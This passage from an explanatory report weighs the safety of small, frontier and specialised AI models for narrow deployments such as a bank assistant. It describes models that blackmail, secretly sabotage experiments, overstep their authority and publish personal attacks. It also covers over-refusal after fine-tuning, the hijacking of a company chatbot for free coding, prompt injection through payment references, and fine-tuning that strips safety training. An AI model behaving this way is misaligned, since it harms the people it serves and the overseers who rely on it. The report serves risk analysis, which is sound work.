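Switching to the small model removes 99% of the expected harm when the model has no account access, because nearly all of that harm comes from excess capability. When the model can access accounts, switching removes only 5%, while capping refunds at $25 removes 90%. If the small model were slightly easier to trick, one extra wrongful refund a month would cancel almost all of its advantage.

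These inputs are invented, and the chance of serious help to a criminal is the hardest to guess. If that chance were 1 in 100 a month, the expected harm would be $50,000, more than twice what the bank pays for the model. Most of that harm would fall on the criminal's victims, so the bank has little reason to include it in its costs.

The table is also based on the assumption that the assistant can do only what the bank permits. That is reasonable for a refund limit that ordinary code enforces, but less so if the assistant can run commands on a computer inside the bank's network, because a model that is good at finding security flaws might reach systems that nobody meant it to access.

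### How much unused ability there is

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested this ability in late 2026. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's machines.

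The bank could use GPT-6.2 Astra to answer questions about opening hours, for about $20,800 a month. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the same model succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a UK cyber test, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168.

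The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the publicly available service. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits. The network had automated protection software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. However, AISI noted that the models might have done better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

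Even so, progress was quick. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A bank that rents a stronger model to handle bereavements and disputed charges may therefore get one that is also better at hacking, even if neither the bank nor the provider wanted that.

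This ability is hard to use through a chat window. The median successful run used 73.1 million tokens, over 13,000 times as many as one question to the bank's assistant. The model also needed tools to run commands and read the results, and an assistant that can only send replies has no such tools. But users can supply them, as some did with a restaurant chain's assistant.

### Customers who want something else

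The restaurant chain Chipotle has an assistant, Pepper, that takes customers' orders. In March 2026, developers noticed that it would also answer complex coding questions and write Python. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes what followed. One developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat window communicated with its server, which let other programs use the model for free. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, then connected Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle soon changed its system to block this.

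Chipotle had not given Pepper access to anyone's code, but Dezendorf's version connected the model to a coding program that people ran themselves. A deployer's permissions control what a model can do in the deployer's own systems. They don't limit what outsiders do with the model's output once they connect the model to their own tools.

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks. By that definition, Pepper was general, even though Chipotle offered it for ordering food. The same model would be specialised if users could only choose from a menu of eighty fixed questions, however many parameters it had.

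The harm in this case was small. The lawyer Joseph DeMarco told Gizmodo it was like taking too many free samples at a supermarket, and the law professor Yafit Lev-Aritz thought Chipotle's costs had hardly changed. A deployer using a frontier model could lose more. At Fable 5.2's price for fresh input, an average agent request on OpenRouter (86,200 tokens) would cost about 69 cents, over 70 times as much as a customer's question. If 100 people each sent 100 such requests a day through the bank's assistant, they could add $6,900 to a normal daily bill of about $630, although caching would reduce this.

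The case also suggests that p can change suddenly. Dezendorf's project page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, got 824 stars, which are the site's form of bookmark, and dozens of people copied the code. The page included step-by-step instructions for doing the same to other large companies' chatbots. The bank might see no misuse for a year, then thousands of cases in the week after someone posts a method that works on its assistant.

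For serious crime, the risk a hijacked assistant adds depends on how much more it helps a criminal than the models they could get elsewhere. Anyone can rent a general model, and a downloaded open-weight model has no provider monitoring its use. In summaries of its 2026 work, AISI reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A hijacked frontier assistant would therefore put a criminal some months ahead of open-weight models, with the provider's safeguards still in place. It would also be free, and the provider would see the bank's account rather than the criminal's. The $500 in the table should cover only the damage from this extra help, not all the damage a criminal might do with AI.

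### A costly mistake inside the role

Air Canada's chatbot caused a well-known loss while doing its assigned job. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced bereavement fares. It told him that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, which was on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

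The chatbot's job was to answer questions about the airline's policies, and it answered one incorrectly. Excess capability did not cause the problem, since a simple program that printed stored answers would have done the same damage if one of them had been wrong.

The mistake cost Air Canada money because the chatbot spoke for the company. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. A company that puts an assistant on its site gives it the authority to speak for the company, even if the assistant has no access to accounts.

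The authority might matter less if a customer talked the bank's assistant into offering a loan at 0%. Moffatt won partly because relying on the chatbot's answer was reasonable, and a customer who had coaxed out an absurd offer would find that harder to show. A smaller model would offer little protection in either case, because typing a promise takes very little ability.

Mistakes within the job can also be a reason to choose a stronger model. At 97% accuracy, a small general model would give the bank's customers 40,000 more wrong answers a month than a frontier model at 99%. If one in 10,000 of those led to a $600 payout, the bank would lose another $2,400 a month. That is nearly five times the $505 reduction in expected harm that the table shows for the small model.

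### Instructions planted in what the model reads

A customer can talk an assistant out of its role in conversation. In a prompt injection, someone instead plants text in material that the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text, and nothing guarantees that it will follow only the deployer's instructions.

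If the bank's assistant reads only the fee schedule and the customer's own messages, outsiders have nowhere to plant instructions for it. Each new source, such as payment references, uploaded documents or incoming emails, gives them a place to do so. A stranger can write a payment reference by sending the customer a small sum.

The damage depends mainly on what the model is permitted to do. If an assistant can only reply to the customer, an instruction planted in a payment reference might make it give that customer a false answer. If it can also change the customer's contact details or send messages elsewhere, the instruction could help a thief take over the account. Changing a phone number is easy, so a small general model could do as much harm as a frontier model.

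Excess capability matters more when the planted instruction calls for a long task, such as searching thousands of files for the valuable ones and trying another method when the first fails. A specialised model that only sorts messages can't do any of this. Planted text might make it choose the wrong label, but the harm is limited to what the bank's code does with that label. A more capable general model may also be better at recognising an out-of-place instruction, which would lower p while its abilities raised h.

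### Actions that nobody asked for

A model can also leave its role without a customer or attacker pushing it. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on "agentic misalignment," in which an AI agent works against the people it is supposed to serve. The researchers gave models from several companies an ordinary office role in a fictional company, with a strong goal and tools for acting on their own. The models then came across an unethical way to achieve the goal or avoid being shut down. They sometimes used it, for example by blackmailing an engineer. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder.

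Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic later studied the causes in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used three tests of this kind, for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the generation tested in the original experiments, acted harmfully in an average of 22% of runs.

They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training had consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for models that mostly chatted but not for agents. In the unfamiliar setting, the model seemed to treat its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and to continue it as an AI in science fiction might. For a deployer, tools can therefore raise both p and h, because they can take the model into situations that its safety training didn't cover and they let it do more harm.

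In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Deployers often choose their own names for their assistants, as Chipotle did with Pepper. One scenario is not enough to show that renaming a model makes it less safe when taking customers' orders, but a deployer could easily test this.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations, which lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the best of the larger sets.

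heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. Some of that improvement may be narrow. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

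*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of the 2025 scenarios, blackmail and espionage, with models from several vendors. None of the 48 responses used the harmful tool, although a length limit cut off some of the blackmail responses. Even if all 48 had been clear refusals, the true rate of harmful tool use across those models could still be as high as about 6%. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios, since models may have learned the published ones.

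These experiments are also artificial. An agent in an ordinary office seldom encounters both a threat to its goal and an unethical way to remove it. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better or worse than it otherwise would.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six developers in more detailed workplace simulations. In one, the model was a research agent at an AI company and had objections to an experiment it was helping to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in eight more. In one of its 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did something unauthorised and didn't disclose it. The other ten models never interfered secretly across 200 runs in total, but all of them sometimes stopped or changed the work without permission and told the team.

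The rates are a poor guide to everyday risk because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, that model also wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

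Some unrequested actions may be well meant. In another simulation, an agent on a company founder's laptop found signs of fraud. GPT-5.5 helped to hide the evidence in some runs, but in one it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop taking action. A bank might sympathise with that warning and still not want its assistant to email a customer's relatives about suspicious payments.

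Lynch and colleagues describe a real case involving an agent that ran on OpenClaw, software that gives models broad permissions for personal use. When a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Any model that can write useful code can probably write an insulting article, so the permission to publish mattered more than excess capability.

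In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents needed their hacking abilities for the test, so the problem was a failure to contain them rather than excess capability.

These rates can't go straight into the formula, because nobody knows how often comparable conflicts arise in narrow jobs. Suppose one request in a million presented the bank's assistant with such a conflict, which would be twice a month. The assistant would misbehave about five times a year at Sonnet 4's rate of 22%, and about once every four years at 1%. If it had no tools, each case would probably be a strange reply to one customer.

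### One failure in many places

The bank can estimate the risks from its own assistant, but it can't see what happens when thousands of other services use the same model. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. Their result, as summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), is that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because everyone using the rule makes the same errors.

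Suppose three banks screen loan applications, and each wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject only one good applicant in 1,000. If a shared model wrongly rejects only 8%, each bank has a reason to switch to it, and total wrong rejections fall when they do. But all three banks now reject the same 80 good applicants in every 1,000.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from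 different companies with different designs. When deployers upgrade to better models, as many did in 2025, their services may therefore start to fail on the same questions.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that used language models to rank real résumés for the same job, with each employer interviewing the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% received none. Some of that gap comes from accurate ranking, since 20 perfect rankings would be identical and leave 75% of applicants without an interview. They also cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg, who argue that monoculture, where employers use the same algorithm, can benefit applicants on average because those who get offers have more employers to choose from.

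How much of the models' agreement is excessive depends on what it is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the conclusion can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. Using random guessing as the baseline makes monoculture easier to find, because both people and models choose some wrong answers more often than others.

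*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast. The outcomes are the same for all three models, so their errors would be correlated even if the models had no bias in common. For example, the errors of two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1. The models may well share biases, but these correlations overstate how much.

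Organisations that use the same model share its mistakes, even if the model can do no more than they need. Ten banks that bought the same specialised banking model, for example, would have this problem. With a general model, the same mistakes can affect more industries, because banks, clinics and software companies can all use it at once.

Security failures can spread in the same way. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's Exchange Online email service may have endangered all of Microsoft's cloud customers, including those who used only some of its closely connected services. They also warn that a system trained on everybody's data is easier to poison, since bad data from one source can affect the results for all users.

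Outages are easier to guard against than shared errors. If a provider's API is down for 0.5% of the month, or 3.6 hours, about 10,000 of the bank's messages go unanswered. The bank can keep a second provider ready for those hours. But that provider's model may misread the same unusual message in the same way, especially if both models are among the most accurate.

### Missing incident data

Two questions help separate harm caused by excess capability from harm caused by poor permissions. Would a less capable model with the same permissions have done the same damage? Would the same model with tighter permissions have done less? For the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, both answers are probably yes, so permissions were the main problem. In Pepper's case, a model that could only sort messages could not have written code, so excess capability mattered, although Chipotle also had to close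 a way into its server.

An investigator can't answer these questions without knowing which model was running and what it could access, and reports often don't identify the model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Gizmodo reports that Pepper runs on Amelia, a conversation product from IPSoft, but doesn't name the language model that wrote the Python. Working out how often requests cause trouble would also require the number that caused none, which companies seldom publish.

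Surveys and opinion pieces often combine the two causes. Computer Weekly's *Smaller, safer AI models may be key to unlocking business value*, by an executive at the software company NinjaOne, cites a survey in which 80% of firms had seen AI agents take rogue actions, such as accessing unauthorised systems. The figure doesn't distinguish agents that were too capable for their jobs from agents that had logins they should never have had. The article recommends small, task-specific models partly because their access rights are limited, but the deployer sets those rights, whatever the size of the model. If a company switched from a frontier model with broad access to a small model with narrow access and then recorded fewer incidents, it wouldn't know which change had helped.

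## Are smaller or specialised models safer in a narrow job?

Choosing a small general model doesn't reliably make an assistant safer. In most tests of whether a model keeps to its assigned role, frontier models do better than small models from the same companies, which is the main evidence against least-capability deployment. Specialised models are harder to judge because these tests don't include them. The fine-tuning that produces them can also weaken the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

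### A test of staying in role

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models keep to a job set by a system prompt. They wrote prompts for 21 roles, including a bank's assistant. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and should not handle, gave examples, and told it to resist attempts to change its instructions. They tested 20 open-weight models and six closed ones.

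For each role, the models received 50 in-scope questions, which they should answer, and 3,351 out-of-scope factual exam questions in subjects such as mathematics, which they should refuse. The models also received a disguised version of each exam question, which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had rewritten to look like part of the job. For the bank's assistant, an algebra problem might become a query about a customer's interest.

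The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

- A is the share of in-scope questions that the model accepts.
- R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised out-of-scope questions.

The harmonic mean is low if either percentage is low, so a model can't score well by answering everything or by refusing everything. GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions. It refused 98.38% of the plain out-of-scope questions and 63.35% of the disguised ones, so R, the average of those two rates, is 80.87%. Its score is therefore 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 / (99.05 + 80.87), or 89.0.

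| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain refused | Disguised refused | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |

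The small models from all three companies scored lower, but for different reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain exam questions, though it refused most of the disguised ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recognised the plain questions but missed the disguised ones. GPT-4o mini was better than GPT-5 at refusing disguised questions, but it refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered.

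Refusing proper questions would matter more to a bank than answering off-topic ones, but the score weighs the two failures equally. If the bank's assistant refused proper questions at GPT-4o mini's rate, it would turn away about 700,000 a month. Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse about 2,000 and answer some off-topic requests, such as algebra homework, which would cost the bank very little.

The exam questions are also harmless. Lei and colleagues treat answering them as a sign that the deployer has lost control of the assistant, but a model that helps with algebra may still refuse to help with a crime. Two of the three pairs compare models from different generations, so some of the gap may come from age rather than size. The high scores don't guarantee safety either, since the researchers got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer out-of-scope coding questions with a stronger, unpublished disguise.

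### Size is only part of it

The Qwen-3 family of open-weight models allows a cleaner comparison. The 235-billion-parameter model scored 77.8, and the 1.7-billion model scored 17.4. But the 8-billion model scored 79.3, higher than the versions with 14, 30, 32 and 235 billion. Llama-3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored only 53.9. A deployer therefore can't predict a model's reliability from its size alone, although the smallest models did badly.

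Lei and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models in a reasoning mode. For the seven model sizes tested both ways, the average score was 44.2 with reasoning and 55.3 without. The average without reasoning is 58.1 if it includes the 235-billion-parameter model, which has no reasoning result. Reasoning lowered the scores of five of the seven models, but raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 65.1 to 88.6 and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 50.9 to 78.7.

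One extra instruction could change the ranking. When the researchers followed each request with a sentence telling the model to forget the text above and focus on its system prompt, Llama-3.3's score rose from 53.9 to 95.0, while GPT-5's rose only to 91.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse with the added sentence because it then refused 43% of proper questions. A bank would have to test such a sentence on its own model.

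One failure can also make the next more likely. In a human-resources role, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain out-of-scope questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53% after it had accepted one disguised question. A customer who gets past the bank's instructions once may find the next attempt much easier.

### Newer models

Small models have since improved, at least at keeping to a topic. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security firm HiddenLayer tested how 32 model configurations handled conflicting instructions. In some scenarios, the user asked for something that the system prompt forbade. In others, the model used a tool to read material, such as a document or email, that contained a planted instruction.

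The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model followed the higher-priority instruction. The middle column covers only rules about permitted topics and opinions.

| Model | All scenarios | Topic and opinion rules | Planted instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 94.3 | 98.6 | 93.0 |
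| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.4 | 99.0 | 92.2 |
| GPT 5 Mini | 88.2 | 83.1 | 86.8 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 68.0 | 91.1 | 53.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 32.9 | 72.6 | 5.4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to its topic almost as well as Opus 4.7. If the bank's assistant reads only the fee schedule and customers' messages, the middle column matters most, and a good small model does nearly as well as a large one. The gap is wider for planted instructions, where GPT 5 Nano failed nearly half the time. The Qwen model did worst despite being large, so size alone doesn't protect a model.

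Reasoning helped in this test. GPT 5.4 scored 87.6 without it and 97.8 with reasoning set to medium, and Gemma 4 31B rose from 85.0 to 94.3. The earlier drop may have been specific to most of the Qwen-3 models or to that kind of test.

Stronger models also seem less likely to promise things they can't do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested requests such as reminders and callbacks. When the models had to work out what they could do, GPT-6.1 Sol made promises it could not keep in 4.4% of replies, compared with 45.9% for open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies, which may have made its rate look lower, but the gap is large. The Air Canada case shows that a company can be made to pay for what its assistant tells a customer.

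### When the model has tools

The advantage of stronger models is less clear once they can act. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 tasks that offer an agent both a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside its authority. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but it could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox, though nobody tells it to.

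| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed it without overstepping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Ministral 3, 14 billion | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Across 13 models, those that completed more tasks generally overstepped more often. Llama 4 Maverick looks safe mainly because it completed so few tasks. The two Qwen3.5 models performed almost identically although one is about a hundred times larger, so skill at the task seems to matter more than parameter count. Ministral 3 had the best record of finishing properly, ahead of much more capable models.

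Every task contained a temptation to overstep, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Cao and colleagues also screened the tasks by running two models on them, and normally kept a task only if at least two of eight runs overstepped. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had the highest rate in the study, 60.5%, which may partly reflect the screening.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found a looser link between ability and overstepping. It tested eight models on security tasks that could be completed only by breaking a stated limit. The two least capable models stayed within the limit most often, probably in part because they seldom got far enough to break it. But Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within it in 70% of runs, more often than the less capable Haiku 4.5 (55%) and Sonnet 4.6 (34%).

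### Models trained for the role

All these tests used general models following instructions, and none included a model trained for its role. They show that a small general model can be a poor substitute for a frontier one, but they provide little evidence about specialised models. The bank's label-sorting model would get a perfect refusal score if it filed every exam question under "other". If it misfiled one, the customer would get an irrelevant answer, such as one about card fees.

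The closest evidence on specialised models that write their own replies comes from training a model to refuse particular requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion. Training raised its refusal rate on these requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but also raised its refusal rate on XSTest, a test of over-caution, from 2% to 74%. The bank would be no better off if training its assistant to avoid politics also made it refuse questions about mortgages.

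Better training examples can reduce wrong refusals. The researchers also trained a model on pairs of similar requests, one to refuse and one to answer. Wrong refusals on new pairs fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The bank could similarly pair "what interest will I pay on £2,000?" with an algebra problem about interest.

*Steering to Say No* (2026) compared instructions with training more directly, using models that handle both images and text. In some settings, system prompts alone produced almost no refusals of out-of-scope requests, and fine-tuning produced more. That supports training a weak model for its role, but it doesn't show whether a trained small model would match an untrained frontier model. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model for the bank role and running it beside Claude Opus on *OffTopicEval* could settle this.

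### What fine-tuning does to safety training

Fine-tuning can undo a provider's safety work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20. The model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ten other examples, which weren't openly harmful but taught the model to put obedience first, had much the same effect.

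Training on ordinary, benign data also weakened safety, though less than training on harmful examples did. This result is more relevant to a bank, which wouldn't train its assistant on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, and that it may also learn to be helpful even when it should refuse.

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how models learn to refuse. Half of one Llama model's replies to harmful requests began with the same words, "I cannot provide information". In their experiments, models learned a fixed refusal much as they would learn any unrelated sentence, with little connection to the request's meaning, and later training easily overwrote it.

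One proposed remedy is to teach refusals that explain what is wrong with the particular request. After safety training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 28.8% of harmful requests if it had learned explained refusals, and 49.3% if it had learned fixed ones. After further, ordinary fine-tuning, the rates rose to 58.7% and 74.8%. For this model, explained refusals gave a better starting point but did not slow the loss of safety. A deployer that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards, whatever the base model's safety record.

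### Narrow training with broad effects

Besides weakening refusals, some fine-tuning can make a model behave harmfully outside the subject it was trained on. In research first released in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that other researchers have since produced it by training models on incorrect advice about many subjects.

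The bank's training data could include bad advice, since some old replies to customers will be wrong. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 data sets, one of which consisted of incorrect financial advice. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Scores run from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result. A model that misbehaved in 20% of replies before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points.

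Ministral 3 14B was the most affected, with an average score of 0.57, followed by Llama-3.3 70B with 0.31. The two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.08 and almost zero. The researchers found no clear link between a model's size and its score. They suspect that their training method reached only part of the Qwen model's unusual design, so its low score may not mean it is robust. Ministral 3 also lost some general ability, which could explain part of its high score.

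The control results are more reassuring for a bank, because models trained on the same questions with good answers scored close to zero. Training on incorrect financial advice had less than half the effect of training on flattering or made-up answers, and most of a bank's old replies are presumably correct. Checking the examples before training should therefore remove most of this risk, though each result comes from a single training run.

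Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think bad examples strengthen a villainous character the model learned from its original training text. Others attribute the effect to the intentions the examples imply, or to the training process. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict how it would behave afterwards, which suggests that the choice of base model matters.

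The effect may also be less robust than it first seemed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. They also found that controlling for answer length removed most of the rapid recovery that earlier work had reported after a little good training. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original research, although they became more discriminatory on other questions.

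Existing remedies, such as limiting how far training can move a model from its starting point, reduce the problem but don't remove it. Some only hide it, so that the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data. Both this problem and the loss of safety training mainly affect models that write replies and still have a general model's abilities. They are less of a concern for models built for a narrow job from the start, such as a classifier that can only choose among eighty labels and so cannot recommend violence.

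### Who watches for misuse

Both the provider and the deployer can monitor a rented model, but if the bank runs its own model, it has to do all the monitoring itself.

A provider can spot rare patterns sooner because it sees far more traffic. Suppose criminals use a new trick in one request per million. The bank would see two cases a month and might miss both. A provider serving a thousand deployers of the same size would see 2,000, and it could block the trick for all of them at once.

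The bank can tell which customer is logged in and whether a request makes sense for that person's accounts, while the provider may see only that the request came from the bank. A provider also has little reason to block a harmless request for Python code. In the Pepper case, Chipotle changed its own system to stop people using the model for free.

Fine-tuning through a provider keeps some of the provider's protection. The provider holds the model's parameters, so it can check the training data and keep screening requests. But checking the data has limits, since a filter for harmful text would find none in the ten obedience examples. No provider has to approve the training of an open-weight model such as Llama 2, which Qi and colleagues also stripped of its safeguards.

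These are reasons to expect a difference, but nobody has measured one here. Losing a provider's monitoring should matter most if the bank runs a general model that writes free text. It matters much less for the label-sorting model.

### How often against how badly

A stronger model may leave its role less often and do more harm when it does. In terms of the earlier estimate of risk, which multiplies the frequency of each failure (p) by its harm (h), a small model is safer against a particular failure if

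p_small / p_frontier < h_frontier / h_small

In the bank example, the estimated harm from serious help to a criminal was $5 million with a frontier model and $50,000 with a small one. The small model could therefore fail this way nearly 100 times as often and still be safer. A wrongful refund does the same harm with either model, so the model that customers can trick less often is safer.

The *OffTopicEval* results give a rough estimate of the left-hand side. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 62.7% of disguised out-of-scope questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 0.8%, a ratio of about 77. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 4.6 times as many as Claude Opus 4.1, and GPT-4o mini answered a fifth as many as GPT-5. All three ratios are below 100, but if the frontier model's help were worth only 50 times as much to a criminal as the smaller model's, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be safer than Flash-Lite. The ratios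 could be quite different for harmful requests than for exam questions.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning. If a small model complied with 1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and all of them afterwards, its failures would rise a hundredfold. If the frontier model also complied with 1%, that increase would cancel the whole advantage in the bank example.

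In Cao and colleagues' tests, more capable models overstepped more often and could also do more harm. This complicates the trade-off for agents, because the bank would have to weigh a weaker agent's safety against the tasks it fails to finish. For an assistant that only chats, the small model's limited abilities count in its favour. If the assistant can also grant refunds, the bank should prefer whichever model is harder to trick, which in the newer tests was usually the stronger one.

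## Can a model be built with only the abilities its task needs?

A model can be built with only the abilities its task needs if the task is as simple as sorting messages. The bank's classifier can attach eighty labels and do nothing else. Researchers have not yet built a model that can write good replies to whatever customers type but has no other abilities. They have had more success at keeping a general model from learning a few dangerous subjects.

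Those two goals have different costs. A provider can remove dangerous knowledge once and sell the result to everybody. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and the removal adds 1%, or $5 million. Split among 10,000 deployers, the removal costs $500 each. A model that keeps only what one task needs is useful only to deployers with that task. The bank would have to pay for its own version and a clinic for another, and both would pay again when they replaced the model.

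Removing dangerous knowledge would also deal with most of the excess risk in the bank example, where nearly all the expected harm from an assistant without account access came from the chance that it would seriously help a criminal.

### Building from specialised parts

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for narrow systems. Everything a computer does consists of simple, fixed operations, so in principle any general ability is made up of specialised ones. They want engineers to build complex systems the same way, from modules that each have a precise description. Engineers can test such a module by itself and give it only the permissions it needs. For example, SHA-256 is a function that only turns files into short fingerprints, and this narrowness has allowed researchers to study it thoroughly for decades.

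El-Mhamdi and colleagues also consider a statistical argument for generality, Stein's paradox. Someone estimating three or more unrelated quantities from noisy data can lower the expected total error by combining the data. They reply that combining data takes more computing and that the pooled data may contain private or malicious material. The paradox also guarantees an improvement only in the total error. The estimate of any one quantity can get worse, so a bank that cares about one task can't rely on the paradox.

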